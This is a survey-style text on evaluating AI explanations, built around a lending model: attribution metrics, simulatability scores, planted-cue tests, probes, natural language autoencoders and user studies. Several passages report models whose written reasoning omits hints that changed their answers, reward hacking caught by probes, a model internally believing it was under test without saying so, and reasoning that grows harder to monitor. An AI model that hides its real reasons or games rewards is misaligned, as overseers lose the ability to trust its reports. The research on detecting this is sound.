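In *DocXEval*, infidelity was one of the two faithfulness metrics that agreed with no other. Even deletion and insertion can conflict, though not in the loan example, where the two areas always add up to 1. Real models are rarely that simple. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which methods that did well on one of these two metrics did poorly on the other.

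Some of the disagreement between studies is avoidable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes it to inconsistent baselines, datasets and thresholds, and keeps these the same for all the methods it compares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a deeper disagreement would remain, because the metrics test different claims about the model.

Suppose a model refuses anyone with high debts or late payments. An applicant has both, but the explanation mentions only the debts. If the tester deletes only the late payments, the model still refuses, so the debts were sufficient. If the tester deletes only the debts, the model also refuses, so the refusal did not depend on them. The explanation therefore passes the sufficiency test and fails the comprehensiveness test, and both results are correct.

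In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure assigns 2 points of the joint effect to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

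Ranking factors by their individual effects would work in this case but not in the previous one, where removing either factor alone changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no universal rule, but ask evaluators to state the claim in an explanation and justify the metric by that claim. This seems sounder than averaging several metrics, since an average that combines tests of different claims doesn't show whether any one of them is true.

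### Methods tuned to their tests

A metric may favour methods that work the same way it does. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that two metrics based on removing text tended to favour methods that leave out one piece at a time. A third metric ranked the methods differently.

Some researchers train a method directly on insertion and deletion scores. This is fine if those scores measure what the user needs, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence, so the method needs to be tested in other ways too. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tested its method on two other metrics and a benchmark of outlined objects, and the method kept its advantage. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) altered the images in two ways and added a metric based on the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class.

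Switching off a method's tuning can also show whether the tuning matters. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined elaborate versions of Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. One version, DiffIG, uses a generative model to steer the path towards better scores on the metric used to test it. With the steering switched off, DiffIG still reached 96% to 99% of its best score. Most of that score appeared to come from averaging over many paths.

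Kavak and Wachinger then compared 15 methods on nine metrics, using three image datasets and two types of classifier. A much simpler method, which uses straight paths and averages over several reference images of random noise, came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. This is unusually consistent, although the winning method is their own and the result covers only image classifiers.

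### Choosing a method and judging the result

These tests are most useful as formative evaluation, because developers can use a surprising score to decide where to look for faults. Lee and colleagues found that DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on one of their networks, where it should have ignored irrelevant inputs. The cause was how Captum, a popular software library, had implemented the method. Applying the method to the correct layer reduced the error to 0.99, and adding a missing normalisation step reduced it to 0.

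No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 identifies a method that the lender could adopt without testing it. Shapley value sampling did well on inputs that cancel each other out and on stability, the gradient did well on small changes, and averaged noise references did well on images. The lender would learn more by running three or four methods on its own model, with barely approved applicants as the reference.

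A summative verdict requires more than a formative one, and it is easier to show that a method fails than that it works. If an attribution hardly changes after all the model's weights are randomised, it can't be describing what the model learned, and the lender can reject the method for that reason alone. To approve a method, the lender should settle the claim, the reference, the metric and the pass mark before seeing any results. It should test the exact model and method it will release, include a random ranking as a control, and use a metric that nobody used to tune the method.

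Stumpf and colleagues list fidelity and stability among the most important measures for an audit. American guidance requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting them. A score of 0.40 on a deletion test would mean little to a regulator. The lender could instead report how often the estimated risk fell below 20% when the two factors named in the letter were changed to the values of a barely approved applicant. It could compare this with how often the risk fell below 20% when two randomly chosen factors were changed in the same way.

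## How is a language model's own explanation checked?

If the lender's model is a language model, it can write its reasons in plain sentences. A deletion test is hard to apply to these sentences because they contain no scores or ranking of the inputs. Randomising the model's parameters doesn't help either. The model then writes gibberish, so its explanation changes completely whether or not the original was faithful.

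A model's fluent explanation can be wrong because the model may produce an answer in one way and describe another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It ran two calculations in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which it had presumably learned from texts written by people.

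Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest a more general reason in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They found that language models can report a privileged set of their internal representations, which exists alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. If the hour of submission affected the lender's refusals only through the automatic processing, the model might be unable to report it.

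### Predicting the answer to a similar question

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds a metric on this idea. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second language model sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

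The metric is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose the predictor forecasts the lender's decisions on 100 applications that resemble earlier ones. It gets 70 right without the explanations and 79 with them. It improved by 9 out of a possible 30, so NSG is 9/30, or 30%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictor less accurate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so NSG was 9.55/27.50, or 34.7%.

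A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. The division adjusts for this limit, but the result still depends on the predictor. Over all the models tested, the predictor Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, which the formula converts to 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, which it converts to 23%. The lender should therefore use the same predictors whenever it compares two versions of its explanations.

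The choice of new questions matters just as much. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs to know what weight the model would give for the bill. Inserting random words creates questions nobody would ask, and changing one feature at a time misses how features interact. Mayne and colleagues instead paired real records that differed in at most two features. They drew 7,000 pairs from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas.

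The study tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, using five predictors. On average, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The benefit varied more by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations had an NSG of −30.4%, meaning the predictors did better without them.

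Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, and no explanation could make those answers fully predictable. This inconsistency was not the main cause. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% measured.

Some explanations suggested the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, killing the men. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.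 The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

An unfaithful explanation can also pass the test by citing a factor that is correlated with the real reason. If the lender's model penalised certain postal codes and its explanations cited low income, the predictor might do well because incomes are lower in those areas. To rule this out, the lender would need pairs of applications with different postal codes but the same income.

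### Does a model know something about itself?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a model that didn't make the decision. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If models have privileged knowledge of themselves, their own explanations should help more than the replacements.

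| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time in the job, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The next profile showed a longer time in the job and more education, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when they had read the model's own explanation and wrong when they had read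 the other model's.

The advantage is small, however. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, so most of it doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Some of the rest may come from the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer and can consult when they explain themselves. The Gemma 3 models produce no such reasoning, and their advantage of 1.7 points fell to 0.8 in a second version of the analysis.

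The advantage may not require a model to observe its own computation, either. A model that tends to give weight to time in the job may also tend to write about it. Such an explanation would help the lender predict what the model will do, but it would describe the model's habits and might not fit every decision.

### Human readers gained less

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people. They used 50 yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each had seven follow-up questions, made by different methods. Twenty-eight participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, then predicted again after reading its explanation.

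Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and the participants were also considering the questions for a second time. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects well. The rise in confidence is much clearer. A loan officer who has to catch the model's mistakes would be worse off if they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

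Participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. The explanation helped when it contained a criterion that applied to the follow-up question. One participant read about free school lunches for eligible students and correctly predicted how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations contained persuasive details that didn't determine the answer to the new question. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

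Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation. A weaker model judge's accuracy rose by about 31 points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. The weaker judge's gain probably overstates how much it learned. Without explanations, it got only 40.5% of one type of follow-up right, which is worse than chance. The judges could decline to guess, which seems to have counted against them, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

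### Planting a cue

Prediction tests use ordinary changes to the input, whereas in a planted-cue experiment researchers add something that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model chooses A without the remark and B with it, the remark probably changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with several types of hint. They then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

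Such percentages need a control, because a model may change its answer for no particular reason. Suppose the lender takes 200 applications that its model approves and adds the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal." The model now refuses 50 of them. With a neutral sentence of the same length, it refuses 10. The manager's expectation therefore accounts for about 40 of the 50 refusals. If 12 explanations mention it, the rate is 24% of all 50 refusals but could be as high as 30% of the roughly 40 it caused.

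The lender also has to decide what counts as a mention. An explanation such as "The manager expects a refusal, but I judged the file on its merits" includes the cue but denies its influence. A low rate of mentions shows only that the model left something out, since the debts and late payments it did mention may have mattered too.

Cue experiments can detect only influences that the tester planted. They also stop working when models learn to ignore the cues, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. If the manager's remark changed only 3 decisions out of 200, the lender would have only those 3 explanations to examine. It would know that this remark rarely changes the model's decisions, but not whether the model's explanations mention the influences that do.

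Later work in 2025 found that written reasoning was more informative when the model needed it to reach the answer. Von Arx and Deng at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used cues that a model could exploit only by working through a long calculation. The calculation then nearly always appeared in the written reasoning.

This reassurance may weaken as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

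### How both kinds of result can be true

A model can leave out the factor that decided a case and still give explanations that are useful on average. Suppose the lender's language model penalises applications submitted after midnight but mentions only debts and late payments in its explanations. The predictor forecasts the model's decisions on 1,000 similar applications, and only 20 of these differ from the originals in whether they arrived after midnight. The explanations could mislead the predictor about all 20 and still raise its accuracy from 70% to 79% by helping with the other 980. NSG would then be 30%, even though a cue experiment on the hour of submission would show that the model never mentions it.

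Mayne and colleagues gave models little reason to hide anything, whereas many of the hints in the cue experiments pointed to something the model should not have used. Mayne and colleagues also say that NSG is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

The lender would worry most about a model that hides discrimination. In the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when a person's race, sex or age changed, but they were when education or occupation changed. This suggests that models had more trouble describing how they use relevant features than disclosing their use of improper ones. But when Mayne and colleagues applied NSG to questions about social stereotypes, two models scored only 9.4% and 2.9%, so the income result is not enough to rule out hidden bias in a lending model.

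For formative evaluation, a breakdown by feature is more useful than the overall NSG. If predictions fail mostly when time in the job changes, the developers know which part of the explanation to work on. For a summative decision, the lender should require a minimum NSG on its own applications and run a separate cue experiment for every factor the law forbids. Failing any of these experiments should mean failing the evaluation, even if the NSG is good.

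### Language models as judges

Mayne and colleagues base their main results on hundreds of thousands of predictions, far more than people could make, so they use language models as readers. This is fairly safe because they compare each prediction with the explaining model's actual behavior. A poor predictor makes the measurement less informative, but an explanation can't score well just because it sounds good.

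That danger is much greater when a judge rates explanations directly. A language model that sees only a refusal and the stated reasons can judge whether those reasons are plausible, but not whether they are faithful. Judges can also be far too generous, like the one in *CARRE*. Deciding whether an explanation cites a planted cue as an influence is easier, and people can check a sample of the decisions by hand.

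Predictors have their own biases. When the first model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Part of the measured benefit therefore comes from correcting this bias, and another model's explanation for the same answer might correct it nearly as well. One predictor, a Gemma model, also seemed to be biased towards explanations from models in its own family.

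Using several predictors reduces these problems. The five predictors' rankings of the 18 models had an agreement score of 0.75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Rankings based on any four predictors were nearly the same, with a score of 0.95.

A model's success as a reader doesn't show that people would succeed. The model judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the participants only about 60% of the time on the questions that Hong and Roth gave to both. The lender can use a language model to check whether an explanation contains useful information, but only officers and applicants can show whether people can extract it.

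### Comparing the account with internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that later stages of the computation use. If researchers can interpret these activations, they have evidence about the model's reasons that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

A simple tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise one thing in the model's activations. The interpretability company Goodfire used probes to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning. The lender could train a probe to detect whether its model represents an applicant's sex. A positive result would show that the information is present but not that it affected the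 decision. To test whether it did, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the decision changed.

A probe finds only what its designers chose to look for. Natural language autoencoders, introduced at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describe activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes their two parts. The verbaliser is a copy of the model that receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, then writes a description. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the original activation from that description alone. Training minimises the difference between the rebuilt activation and the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect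 reconstruction and 0.75 if the average squared error is a quarter of the variance among the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it hadn't written this, and they confirmed the findings with other methods. The lender could audit a refusal in the same way. If the description mentioned the late hour but the model's own explanation mentioned only debts, the developers could change the hour and see whether the decision changed.

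The descriptions need checking because training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) divided the checking among three model judges and gave each only the information it needed. The first answered questions from the description alone, to show how much information the description contained. The second compared every claim with the text the model had been reading, and had to quote evidence for any claim it marked as supported or contradicted. The third looked only for faults in the writing.

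For the first judge, Lek and colleagues added a control against vague descriptions. For the sentence "Alice lent Bob a book", the judge had to say who lent the book, once from a description of that sentence and once from a description of "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentioned only a loan and a book would do equally well in both cases, so it would get no credit.

Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge could use the autoencoders' descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, yet 76% to 93% of the claims in them were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one test, a sentence gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description invented several other names. When the researchers trained new autoencoders, invented claims and writing faults became more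 common as reconstruction improved. A false detail can still help the reconstructor if it points in roughly the right direction. A training method that rewards descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations limited this increase while keeping much of the benefit.

The judge checked claims against the source text, not against the model's computation, so these figures may count some correct descriptions as unsupported. For example, a model may internally represent that it is in a test when the text doesn't mention one. This could explain some of the unsupported claims, but not the invented names.

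An explanation can be false even when its reconstruction score is good. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the two parts of the autoencoder consistently developed private codes, with the verbaliser writing false statements that the reconstructor had learned to use. Similarly, if two colleagues agreed to write "sunny" whenever an applicant had high debts, they would understand each other but mislead everyone else.

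Critics also suspect that a verbaliser may just rewrite the text the model is reading, an objection known as text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The verbaliser's descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. The verbaliser could not have copied the word from the text, but it might have guessed it from the hints.

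In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the concern about models doing more reasoning without writing it down makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. If an autoencoder's description conflicted with the model's own explanation, the lender would have good reason to investigate, but not enough to reject the explanation. A lender that rents its model from another company usually can't see the activations, so it would have to rely on changing the applications and watching the decisions.

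## How is it shown that explanations help their users?

An explanation can pass every check against the model and still not improve a loan officer's decisions. To find out whether it helps, the lender has to compare officers' decisions with and without it. Researchers seldom make this comparison well. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers that included user studies. They concluded that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and poorly reflected real users and applications.

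*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, included an evaluation with people. This figure is probably too low, because the search first narrowed the papers to 253 that explicitly used terms such as "user experiments", and Pičulin and colleagues found nearly five times as many papers with user studies.

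### Designing the comparison

Suppose the lender has finished its explanations and must decide whether to give them to all its officers. It chooses 100 past loans, hides the outcomes, and randomly divides its officers into four groups that all judge the same loans. One group works without the model. Another sees the model's recommendation to approve or refuse, a third sees the recommendation with a placebo explanation, and the last sees it with the real explanation.

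The effect of the explanation is the difference between the officers who saw the recommendation with an explanation and those who saw only the recommendation. If the lender compared the first group with officers working alone, it would attribute the recommendation's effect to the explanation as well. Including officers who work alone is still useful because it shows whether the system as a whole improves on current practice.

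A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information, for example "The model weighed all the details of this application and found the risk too high." The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences, as Shymanski and colleagues recount. Like a real explanation, a placebo gives users the impression that the system's decision has been explained. If the real explanation helps them more, its content is the likely reason.

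The participants should be the people who will use the explanations, rather than online volunteers who have never had to refuse anyone a loan. They should work on their usual screens, with their usual time per file. Using past loans is also a compromise, because the lender approved all of these borrowers, so they are probably safer than applicants in general.

Some of the recommendations must be wrong, ideally about as often as in practice. If the model were right about all 100 files, the most successful explanation would be the one that led officers to accept the most recommendations.

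Before the study starts, the lender should write down which outcome will decide whether to launch, how large an improvement would justify launching, and how it will analyse the results. Otherwise it can easily find a result that looks like success. With ten unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

A small lender may not have enough officers for four groups. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that separates the effect of a prediction from the additional effect of its explanation by revealing information in stages. Each officer could decide alone, again after seeing the recommendation, and a third time after reading the explanation. This needs fewer people because each officer serves as their own comparison. However, officers would see the advice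 immediately in their daily work, and people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer.

### An experiment with placebo explanations

Shymanski and colleagues had 189 online participants learn to choose the best age for Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. The participants practised on ten invented cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third saw nothing more. Another third read placebo explanations, such as a statement that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest read that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments, a reason they could apply to other cases. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

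In these new cases, participants who had read the useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebos and 2.87 years after no explanations. The advantage over the placebo group was statistically significant, but the advantage over the group without explanations was not (p = 0.07, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect). However, the useful explanations led to significantly larger bonuses than either placebos or no explanations.

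Yet the two groups that had read explanations differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale in how satisfied they were with the AI agent. A lender that relied on this rating would have thought the placebo was as good as the real explanation.

The rating is a rather weak test of satisfaction with explanations, though, because two of its three statements were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it. Participants also rated how much the explanations had helped them understand. The useful explanations scored slightly higher on this, but the study could establish neither a difference nor equality. People who made smaller errors in the test were also more satisfied with the practice section, so a high rating may partly reflect that someone found the task easy.

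All the answers in this experiment were correct, so the experiment shows that a good explanation can teach a rule, but not that it helps people notice bad advice.

### Measuring satisfaction

On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the explanation

1. makes them understand how the system works;
2. is satisfying;
3. has enough detail;
4. seems complete;
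5. tells them how to use the system;
6. is useful to their goals;
7. shows them how accurate the system is;
8. lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

According to *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the designers first showed nine candidate items to 35 people at a DARPA meeting, most of them researchers or computer scientists. These people judged whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, but did not rate any explanations. Many found an item about irrelevant details confusing, and the designers dropped it.

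Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items correlate, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. The paper treats this as evidence of excellent reliability. But the only respondents it has described by that point are the 35 people at the meeting, so the figure seems to come from opinions about the items, not from users rating explanations.

Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. An average of 42.75 is impossible with eight items worth up to 5 points each, because the maximum is 40. The raters may have used a longer version, since nine items could total 45. The paper also reports an F statistic of 0.455 with a p-value below 0.08, but an F of 0.455 in this test corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5. An F of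 4.55 would fit, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. Even then, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), doesn't settle the question because it leaves out the validation figures. It also drops the scale's item about when to trust the system. This leaves seven items and lowers the highest possible total from 40 to 35, so the lender should say which version it used.

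The lender can still use the scale to learn that officers find an explanation incomplete or useless for their work. It is less clear whether the scale can distinguish between two competent explanations, because the bad explanations in the trial were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, which made them much easier to spot than a slightly unhelpful refusal letter. Other instruments have similar problems, and Mangold and colleagues list missing validation and standardisation among the main weaknesses of the user studies they reviewed.

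### Testing what users understand

Satisfied officers may still misunderstand how the model works. *Measures for explainable AI* describes about a dozen ways to find out what people's mental models contain, and four of them would suit the lender well.

- **Prediction.** Officers read new applications and say what the model will recommend, how confident they are and why. This is quick, but the result depends on which applications the lender chooses, and somebody has to analyse the written reasons.
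- **Teach-back.** Officers explain the model in their own words, as if to a new colleague. One might say that the model counts mortgages as debts, which it does not. The exercise may itself improve the understanding it measures.
- **Glitch-finding.** Officers read an account of the model into which the lender has inserted mistakes, such as "A late payment counts the same however old it is", and try to find them. People can miss a mistake because they explain away whatever doesn't fit their own simplified picture.
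- **Diagrams.** Officers draw the factors in a decision and connect them with labelled arrows. A diagram can show that someone thinks savings reduce the effect of late payments, but it takes time to draw.

The lender can score the last three by breaking an expert's account into separate statements. If the expert's account of the model has eight statements and an officer's contains four of them, the officer's account is 50% complete. The lender needs to count any false statements separately.

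Prediction scores need a baseline because officers can predict many recommendations by judging the cases themselves. Suppose the model is right on 80% of files and an officer who knows nothing about the model is right on 75%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the officer will predict 65% of the recommendations correctly. A score of 70% after reading the explanations would then be only five percentage points above the baseline.

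One solution is to test people before and after they read the explanation, as Hong and Roth did. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* did the same with predictions about a self-driving car and accounted for participants' confidence. The lender could also include files on which the model departs from common sense, and record how far off each wrong prediction was, as in *Loss in Value*.

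Participants can correctly predict a model's output for the wrong reason. *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for a model that detects pneumonia in X-ray images, therefore asked participants first to predict the model's classifications, then to describe what they thought it used to identify pneumonia and healthy lungs.

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one task because different tasks often give different results. In one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. The paper considers 10 to 12 representative participants enough for the longer tasks. If their understanding matches their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

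### Trust and reliance

The Trust Scale in the same paper has eight statements on topics such as confidence, predictability and wariness. One is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". An officer who strongly agrees with this about a model that is right 80% of the time trusts it too much, so the lender should not treat a higher total as a better result. It could instead ask officers how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right. An answer of 80 would show well-calibrated trust, while 95 would suggest too much trust. The paper also suggests repeating some of the questions during the work, since trust changes with experience and can fall sharply after an obvious error.

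People's reported trust in an AI system may reflect its explanations more than the system itself. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in an autonomous car that explained its decisions. Participants rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical.

Other researchers look at behaviour. According to *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, some studies measure trust by the percentage of recommendations that people accept. The invented results below show why that percentage can mislead. The model is right on 80 of the 100 files and wrong on 20, and the table gives a typical officer's decisions with and without explanations.

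| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (80 files) | 70 (87.5%) | 76 (95%) |
| Follows wrong advice (20 files) | 12 (60%) | 17 (85%) |
| Agrees with the model (100 files) | 82 | 93 |
| Decides correctly (100 files) | 78 | 79 |

Without explanations, the officer follows 70 right recommendations and rejects 8 wrong ones, making 78 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows 76 right ones but rejects only 3 wrong ones, making 79 correct decisions. Agreement with the system rises by 11 points, which a vendor might advertise as greater trust, while accuracy rises by 1 point.

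The explanations also made the officer worse at telling good advice from bad. The officer was 27.5 percentage points more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice without explanations, but only 10 points more likely with them. If reliance had become more appropriate, this gap would have widened.

The small gain in accuracy could even lose the lender money. Suppose the six additional correct decisions are loans to people who repay, each worth 600 euros to the lender, and the five additional mistakes are loans to people who default, each costing 6,000 euros. With the explanations, the lender would gain 3,600 euros and lose 30,000. This is a good reason to choose the main outcome carefully and before anyone has seen the results.

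Detecting the increase in over-reliance also takes far fewer decisions than detecting the change in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 78% to 79% correct, the lender would need roughly 26,000 decisions in each group. For the same chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 85% in following wrong advice, it would need fewer than 50 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. Both figures assume that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same officer are not, so the real numbers would be higher. A study that reports "no significant effect on accuracy" may therefore have missed a serious change in behaviour that its own data could reveal.

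### Joint performance

In the example, the officer with explanations gets 79 files right and the model alone gets 80, so the lender would do slightly better by following the model every time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) uses the word synergy for the difference between what a person and an AI achieve together and what the better of the two achieves alone. Synergy is negative in this example, although the officer might get even fewer files right without any help from the model.

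Accuracy is only one part of joint performance. The lender could also measure how long each file takes, how easily officers can correct the model's mistakes, and how many files they need to reach a set standard. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests this last measure as a fair way to compare systems. It also suggests comparing a system with a version of itself whose explanations no longer work properly.

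Measuring how quickly loan officers learn makes sense only if they can find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning* reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that in only 10 did any participants find out the correct outcomes. None of the 74 tested the effect of this feedback by giving it to only some participants. Loan officers eventually hear about defaults, so a one-hour experiment without feedback could underestimate what explanations do for them over a year.

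A measurement doesn't determine what score is good enough. *Measures for explainable AI* illustrates this with two kinds of surgeon. A carpal tunnel surgeon who succeeded less than 90% of the time might be in trouble, but a spinal surgeon with a 90% success rate would be a miracle worker. The lender has to set its threshold based on what mistakes cost and what its officers already achieve.

### Experiments on people's decisions

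Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe two studies by their research group, one of which comes close to the ideal design. In that study, the group worked with the financial start-up Feedzai to test explanations on professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real past e-commerce transactions whose outcomes the researchers knew. The analysts saw either the model's score alone or the score with an explanation from one of three popular attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter. None of the methods improved the analysts' average performance over the score alone. This study is the closest available parallel to the lender's officers using its attribution, and it gives the lender little reason to expect an improvement.

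The second study concerned the organisers of scientific conferences, who have to match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Working with an expert on peer review, the group designed a simplified task in which participants matched a summary with the right article from several candidates. Some saw highlights from popular explanation methods. Most of these participants believed the highlights helped them, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, these methods did not clearly highlight a passage about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

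The participants in this second study were not conference organisers, so the result is less directly relevant to real practice than Feedzai's. But it does show people confidently endorsing help that made them worse at the task.

Explanations may also persuade people to accept wrong advice. Chen and Talwalkar cite several other teams with similar findings, including Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Empty explanations, or placebos, can have such effects too. Shymanski and colleagues mention a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebos raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real explanations did. They also mention one by Pias and colleagues in which placebos strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

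*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing participants an AI's prediction alone, with a neutral explanation, or with one of two kinds of deliberately persuasive explanation. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 participants (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both persuasive kinds. This comparison was exploratory, but the paper's other results also showed no sign that persuasion improved decisions.

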